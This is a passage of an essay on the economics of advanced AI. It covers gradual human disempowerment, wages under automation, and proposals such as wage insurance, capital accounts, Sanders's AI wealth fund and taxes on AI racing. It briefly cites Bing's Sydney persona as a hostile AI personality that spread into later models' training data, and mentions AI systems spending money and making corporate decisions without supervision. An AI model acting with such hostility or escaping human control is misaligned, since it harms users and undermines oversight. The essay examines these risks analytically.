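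As wages disappear, companies have less reason to make what workers want. More of the economy might go into supplying AI systems and the companies that run them, and these would also compete with households for land and energy. Housing could become unaffordable even as entertainment became almost free.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, so a harmful ideology could outlast the community it damaged. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney as an early example, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some of those models now imitate Sydney with little prompting.

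Sydney did little harm, and the step about culture is the most speculative part of the argument. People could also lose influence over culture without losing culture itself. Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and wider audiences than before, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. States that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and use AI for policing and defence. Elections might continue, but officials would lose little by ignoring the result. A government that wanted to keep people in these roles would fear falling behind a foreign rival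 that replaced them with AI.

A state would have less reason to share wealth with its citizens if AI made their work less necessary and their strikes and revolts less dangerous. The winner in Mohseni's model is in a similar position with its former rivals.

These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising for more automation. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they will depend on it for income just as it stops needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

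Oil states provide only suggestive evidence. Norway remained a democracy after becoming a major oil exporter, so good institutions can survive a windfall if they were in place before it. However, Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, which a fully automated state would not.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This criticism is reasonable because millions of people who lost their jobs could at first still vote to slow automation. But they would have to do so before their votes stopped mattering, and a country that slowed down alone would still face competition from abroad.

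### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Economists often reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. They argue that even if AI is better at everything, people can earn a living by doing the work where AI's advantage is smallest. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 20 contracts or 10 lesson plans, while a person can write one of either. If an hour of the AI's time costs $100, a contract is worth $5 and a lesson plan $10. The person would earn more by writing lesson plans, making $10 an hour instead of $5.

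This shows that the person gains from trade, but not that the wage is enough to live on. No one will pay more than $10 for an hour of the person's work, because the AI can do the same work for that price. If computing costs halve every two years, the most the person can earn falls to $5 an hour after two years and to about 31 cents after ten. An hour's wage would still buy two contracts, because their price falls with computing costs, but it would buy very little food.

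Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models how machines affect wages across the whole economy. In the model, wages rise while machines do only a few jobs, because the machines make the remaining human work more valuable. Once machines can do most jobs, wages fall as fast as the price of computers and can drop below what a person needs to survive. Meanwhile, world output grows by 45% a year instead of 4.3%, doubling every 18 months.

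People might still prefer some services from a human, such as a waiter or a priest. In one version of the model, this preference keeps labour's share of output at 5%, down from 25%. By Hanson's formulas, if the change happened overnight, wages would drop to a fifth of their old level and then grow with the economy, recovering in five to six years, which would be a good outcome for anyone who could survive until then.

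Wages could also rise without this preference. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would greatly increase growth and reduce labour's share of income, but could either raise or lower wages. The result depends partly on natural resources and on which kinds of technology improve. If output grew a hundredfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would rise tenfold, but they would halve if the share fell to 0.3%. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes an economy in which machines can produce everything without people but still make human work more productive, and wages are high even though labour's share is low.

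Workers who could no longer compete with AI on price could in principle trade only with one another, growing food and building houses much as people do today, if they had enough land, energy and materials. Unless they already owned enough of these, they would have to outbid AI companies for them.

### What job figures can show

Employment figures from late 2026 can show whether particular jobs are disappearing, but not whether people will eventually lose their economic power. In Hanson's model, wages rise before they fall, and a simple projection by Kulveit and colleagues has the same shape. Both would therefore predict a healthy job market at an early stage of automation. Weak hiring in a job that AI does well is slightly better evidence of displacement, but high interest rates or earlier over-hiring can also cause it, and the people affected may find other work.

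A lasting fall in labour's share of income across many industries, combined with unusually fast growth, would be much stronger evidence. Hanson, while stressing the uncertainty, cited a projection from historical trends that the world economy would begin doubling every year or two around 2025, but growth has not come close to that rate.

Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and other capital. They suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they make. These measures could reveal a loss of control that doesn't appear in employment figures, because a manager can keep a job and a salary while approving whatever an AI recommends.

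### Property, abundance and generosity

People who own capital don't need high wages. In Hanson's model, human incomes can rise very quickly if people keep a fixed fraction of all capital. Secure property rights would help them keep it, but would do nothing for people who own little. Property rights also don't stop an owner's share from shrinking if others reinvest more. And courts may be unable to protect property from a government that no longer needs the owners' taxes or cooperation.

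Abundance might make the strong less interested in taking from the weak. Assadi discusses an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that prosperity has two opposite effects. It gives people more to take from one another, but those who are already rich gain less satisfaction from taking it. Garfinkel thinks the second effect is stronger, since people seem to become satisfied quickly enough. Assadi points out that this describes human psychology today, which could change. Competition might also favour AI systems or organisations that are never satisfied.

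The winners might also be kind. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander's essay, argues that his pessimism depends on people being completely selfish, and that making them 95% selfish would be enough to escape the trap. The capital example gives this some support. If the owners of the other 99% gave away 1% of their capital in the first year, the people outside the industry would roughly double their wealth. If such gifts slowed the growth of an owner's capital from 25% a year to 24%, the owner would still have about 45% of their original share after a century. Because small gifts reduce the giver's share so slowly, they could protect people from poverty for a long time. But the recipients would have no power over the giver, who could stop at any time.

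### One authority over every competitor

Assadi identifies three developments that could stop competition from deciding the future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that almost nobody wants. Several powers could agree to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their rivals, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them.

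If all three must be ruled out before competition takes over, the chances of each failing to appear can be multiplied. Someone who thinks each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the others have failed, should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. To get below 1%, they would have to be about 80% sure that each will appear, or nearly certain that one will. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but the calculation shows how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger.

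A world government would be the most direct remedy, but it could also become a global tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state would have no outside world to be compared with and could stagnate without falling behind rivals. Today, people can flee a bad government, and its rivals may outgrow it. AI officials, which don't age, could make such a world state last even longer.

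A world government also wouldn't make people important to their rulers again. With no rivals, it could keep human workers and soldiers even if they were less efficient than AI, but it could also replace them with AI whenever it liked. People would be safe only if they kept some power that the government couldn't take away, such as control over whether its AI systems keep running.

Assadi thinks an agreement among several powers may be more promising than a world government. Each power would still have rivals to restrain it, but they would all have to trust the system that enforced the agreement. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative had to write inspection software that looked legitimate but could pass off fake warheads as real. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. An AI system that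 two powers built together would be far harder to check than a short program. The powers might do better to start with limits that inspectors can observe directly, such as a minimum number of human police and soldiers, who could still refuse an order.

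## Giving people outside the race a lasting share

People who own enough capital can live well even if wages collapse, but most people own very little. Gardels reports in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth of Americans hold 93% of all shares. Governments could give everyone else an income, a stake in AI companies or a right to use AI. These measures differ in who pays and how easily someone could later take the benefit away.

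| Measure | Who pays | What the recipient owns | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Taxpayers | Nothing | Any later legislature |
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | A claim that soon expires | A later legislature |
| Capital accounts | Taxpayers, or companies that give shares | Investments in their own name | Hardly anyone, but the owner can spend them |
| Public wealth fund | AI companies' shareholders | Nothing directly, since the state owns the shares | A later legislature |
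| Tax on exceptional profits | Shareholders of the most profitable companies | Nothing | A later legislature |
| Right to AI services or computing power | AI companies or taxpayers | The use of a service | Whoever supplies it |

### Income from the state

In June, Anthropic (2026) published an economic framework for the United States that ties each measure to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would offer wage insurance and expand capital accounts. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and make monthly payments to people whose benefits had run out. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the country might need a universal basic income, though Anthropic isn't yet ready to recommend specific policies for that case.

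Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If it covered half the loss, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 a year to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year until the coverage ended. Someone who found no work would get nothing. Anthropic cites American evidence that such insurance can pay for itself, because more people go back to work, which reduces benefit claims and raises tax revenue. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, is using a grant announced in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) to design a variant that would pay out when a whole occupation changes.

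Cash transfers can reach people without jobs, but automation could weaken the taxes that fund them, because the United States taxes wages more heavily than capital. Suppose the rates are 30% on wages and 15% on income from capital. If labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 20%, tax revenue falls from 24% of national income to 18%. Fast growth could make up for the loss, since revenue would still grow by half if national income doubled. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests funding a basic income with taxes on AI companies or a higher tax on capital gains.

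A legislature can end any of these payments by changing the law, and sometimes by doing nothing. American unemployment benefits are supposed to last longer when a state's unemployment is high, but the triggers for extending them can work late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making the extension automatic. Politicians who wanted to stop the payments would then have to vote against them openly.

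### Shares in people's own names

The US government has begun putting money into investment accounts for newborn children. Anthropic wants to extend these accounts to all working-age adults, starting with people entering the workforce and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. It also wants companies or the government to be able to fund them with shares in AI companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the accounts can currently hold only index funds. But most index funds of large American companies already include Nvidia and Google's parent company.

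The accounts would help little if people lost their jobs soon. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and $3,900 in twenty. The accounts would be worth much more if they held AI shares before a boom. If those shares rose tenfold, $1,000 would become $10,000, and a government that waited until then would need $10,000 to buy the same stake. Building workers' stakes "before disruption arrives" is one of five priorities for Anthropic's economic research fund.

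Early ownership also best answers the objection that income without bargaining power won't last. People can demand shares while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes. Once the shares are private property, the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes them. A later government could still tax the accounts heavily or restrict withdrawals, and one that no longer feared its citizens or its courts could ignore the Constitution.

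In the meantime, owners may sell their shares. Anthropic would let them withdraw money for retraining or relocation, so the first people to lose their jobs might sell before the shares had gained much value, as many Russians did with their vouchers in the 1990s. An account that paid out only its income would prevent such sales but would be less useful in an emergency.

### A fund that owns half of every company

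Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June that would create a public fund through a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) estimates that a yearly payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its remaining shares each year to raise that money. Its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to 30% after ten years and 18% after twenty.

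Alaska already has a public fund, built up mostly from oil revenue. The summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the fund's assets at more than $89 billion and its 2025 dividend at $1,000 per Alaskan. That dividend was less than 1% of the fund's assets, which come to roughly $120,000 per resident. Most of what the state takes from the fund now pays for public services.

Alaskans have kept their Permanent Fund for decades, but they have no firm right to an income from it. The state's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the yearly dividend. In 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, to roughly $1,000, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could.

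Sanders's fund would be less secure than Alaska's, because Congress could abolish it by passing another law and, since the government would own the shares, citizens would be owed no compensation. Creating the fund may also be difficult. A congressional report warned that the tax could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). If courts protect property strongly, a fund like this will be harder to set up, but people will find it easier to keep shares they already own.

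OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), which the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory," also proposes a public wealth fund. The fund could invest in companies that use AI as well as those that build it. That would be safer than investing only in AI developers if competition kept AI cheap and most of the profit went to its users. The paper doesn't settle where the money would come from, but Gardels reports that Altman has elsewhere suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares.

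If the fund kept all of these shares, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 28. After 18 months, the length of the takeoff in Gan's baseline, it would own less than 4%. Sanders's tax would take effect within 90 days of becoming law, so the public would own its full share much sooner.

OpenAI was also in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $7. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want such arrangements partly as insurance against regulation. That is plausible, since a government that owns AI shares loses money when a new rule lowers their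 price.

### Votes as well as money

Sanders's bill would also give the public a say in how companies develop AI. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half of the votes, the commission could block most shareholder resolutions but couldn't pass one alone.

A fund that owned half of every leading American lab would have good reasons to slow them all down. It would gain nothing when one lab took customers from another, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy its whole investment. But it would pay out 5% of its market value each year, so commissioners who wanted larger payments might prefer faster growth. The fund wouldn't own Chinese labs, so it could also want the American labs to beat them.

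The bill would also require companies such as Google to separate their AI businesses from everything else, which could speed up the race. In Gan's model, a lab is less desperate to win if it would still have a business after losing. If separation halved the value of that business for each lab, the racing condition would rise from 8.3% to 10.75%, labs would put as much compute as they could into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 81%. Shareholders who owned both companies after a split might restrain the AI company, but its managers would have less to fall back on.

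### How taxes change the race

Gan doesn't model taxes, so the figures below are new calculations from Gan's racing condition, V = Nr + k(N − 1)p, where p is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own. As before, three labs each have a business worth 1 and compete for a prize worth 3, so p is one half.

A 50% tax on all of this value leaves the winner with 2 instead of 4 and each loser with 0.5 instead of 1. The prize is still half of the value the labs keep, so the racing condition stays at 8.3%. A 50% tax on the prize alone works like the earlier donation of half the prize to charities that no lab cares about. It cuts the prize to a third of the value the labs keep and lowers the condition to 5.75%.

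| Tax | Racing condition | Chance of catastrophe | Public gets if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% of everything | 8.3% | 75% | 3 |
| 50% of the prize | 5.75% | About 60% | 1.5 |
| 75% of the prize | 3.75% | About 42% | 2.25 |
| 100% of the prize | 0.75% | 12% | 3 |

A 50% tax on everything and a 100% tax on the prize would each raise 3 if there were no catastrophe, but the public is much more likely to survive under the tax on the prize. Allowing for the chance of catastrophe, the tax on everything raises 0.75 on average and the tax on the prize about 2.6. If the prize is taxed at only 50%, that tax raises 0.6 on average, slightly less than the tax on everything. A finance ministry that compared the two taxes at 50% and looked only at expected revenue might therefore choose the tax on everything, which does nothing to slow the race.

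Most current proposals come close to taxing winners and losers alike. Sanders's proposal and Altman's levy would each take the same fraction of every large AI company. The levies on AI use that Anthropic mentions, based on tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), compute or revenue, would also fall on both winners and losers. These taxes could pay people outside the race generously without giving any lab a reason to slow down. A tax with higher rates on exceptional profits would give labs more reason to slow down, because the winner would pay a larger fraction than the losers.

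The prize would be hard to tax. Tax officials would have to work out how much of a company's profit came from winning the race and how much from running a good business, and companies would have to believe that the government could still collect from the winner. A 100% tax would also discourage investors from funding useful AI, an effect the model leaves out. And if AI is less dangerous, the tax does less to slow the race. In Gan's case with a 25% chance of catastrophe, a 50% tax on the prize lowers the racing condition only from about 1.7% to 1.4%.

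### A right to use AI

OpenAI's April paper argues that people need access to AI to take part in the economy, much as they need literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. OpenAI already offers ChatGPT for free and supports policies to make useful AI more affordable. It has also given a grant to the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, to develop a framework for a "Right to AI".

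Free access could help someone who can't pay for a lawyer or a tutor, but it wouldn't replace a salary. If everyone has the same assistant, few people can earn a living by selling what it produces. In the passages Gardels quotes, OpenAI also says taking part in the AI economy shouldn't depend on access to the most powerful models. That may make sense for safety, but it would leave most people with weaker systems than the companies and governments they deal with. A company can also change or withdraw a free service at any time unless the law prevents this.

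A right to computing power would be worth more if its holder could rent it out. Its value would also depend on whether the law promised a fixed amount or a fixed share. If an hour of an AI system's time sells for $100 and computing costs halve every two years, the same hour sells for about $3 after ten years. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a fixed amount also shrinks to a thousandth of its original share within five years. A fixed share would grow with total compute, but someone would have to keep supplying chips to people who had paid nothing for them. The company or government that controlled the data centres could still switch those chips off.

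### If companies move abroad

Critics of Sanders's bill told The Center Square that it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. Moving offshore could also undermine a tax on the prize. By Gan's formula, a lab that escaped the tax would have as much reason to hurry as before, while its taxed rivals slowed down, so it would be more likely to win.

The bill tries to prevent this by treating a company as American if its managers still run it from the United States or if most of its shareholders stay the same after it moves. These rules would make it hard for Anthropic or OpenAI to move only on paper, but they would do less to stop people from starting new companies abroad. The tax also applies to new companies when their annual AI sales reach $200 million. If investors value a company at 20 times its sales, reaching that threshold would cost its shareholders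 about $2 billion. Many founders would presumably keep sales below it, sell to a larger company or start abroad. A tax that rose gradually would avoid the sudden loss.

Governments can instead tax AI where people use it. This tax is harder to avoid, because a company can move its headquarters to a low-tax country more easily than it can give up its American customers. But it raises prices for those customers, and it would leave the winner's share about the same, so companies would have about as much incentive to race.

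### Countries with no AI industry

None of these national schemes would do much for someone in Malawi or Bolivia. If Sanders's fund shared its first 5% payout equally among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. Americans would have to give up almost all of their $1,000, and it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to that. The sum could become important if AI companies grew enormously, so countries might find it easier to agree now on how to divide future growth than on how to divide today's value.

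An international fund would also need a way to pay people. Anthropic notes that only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, and that many existing systems couldn't cope with sudden job losses. It wants countries to invest early in identity, payment and tax systems. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation promises money to help governments deliver these programmes.

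Plans for an international fund are at a much earlier stage than the American ones. The Windfall Trust will use its OpenAI grant partly to set up an international working group on economic preparedness and coordination. OpenAI is dividing $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models among its 14 grant projects, and expects results in 2027.

Countries don't need to wait for an agreement to tax what their people and businesses spend on foreign AI. Local users would bear some of the cost, and a country with a small market would have little power if the supplier threatened to leave. Several countries that set the same tax would have more bargaining power.

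Countries outside the race can also buy shares in the leading AI companies. Sanders's estimate implies that the largest American ones are worth about $14 trillion. A country with a national income of $100 billion could invest 1% of it, $1 billion, and own about 0.007% of these companies. If their value rose tenfold, the stake would be worth a tenth of the country's present yearly income. The country would not have to rely on a promise from the winner, but it would still depend on American courts to protect its rights. The shares could also fall, and a poor country might gain more by spending the $1 billion on clinics or power lines. Richer countries or development banks could reduce the risk by lending the money and requiring repayment only if the shares rose.
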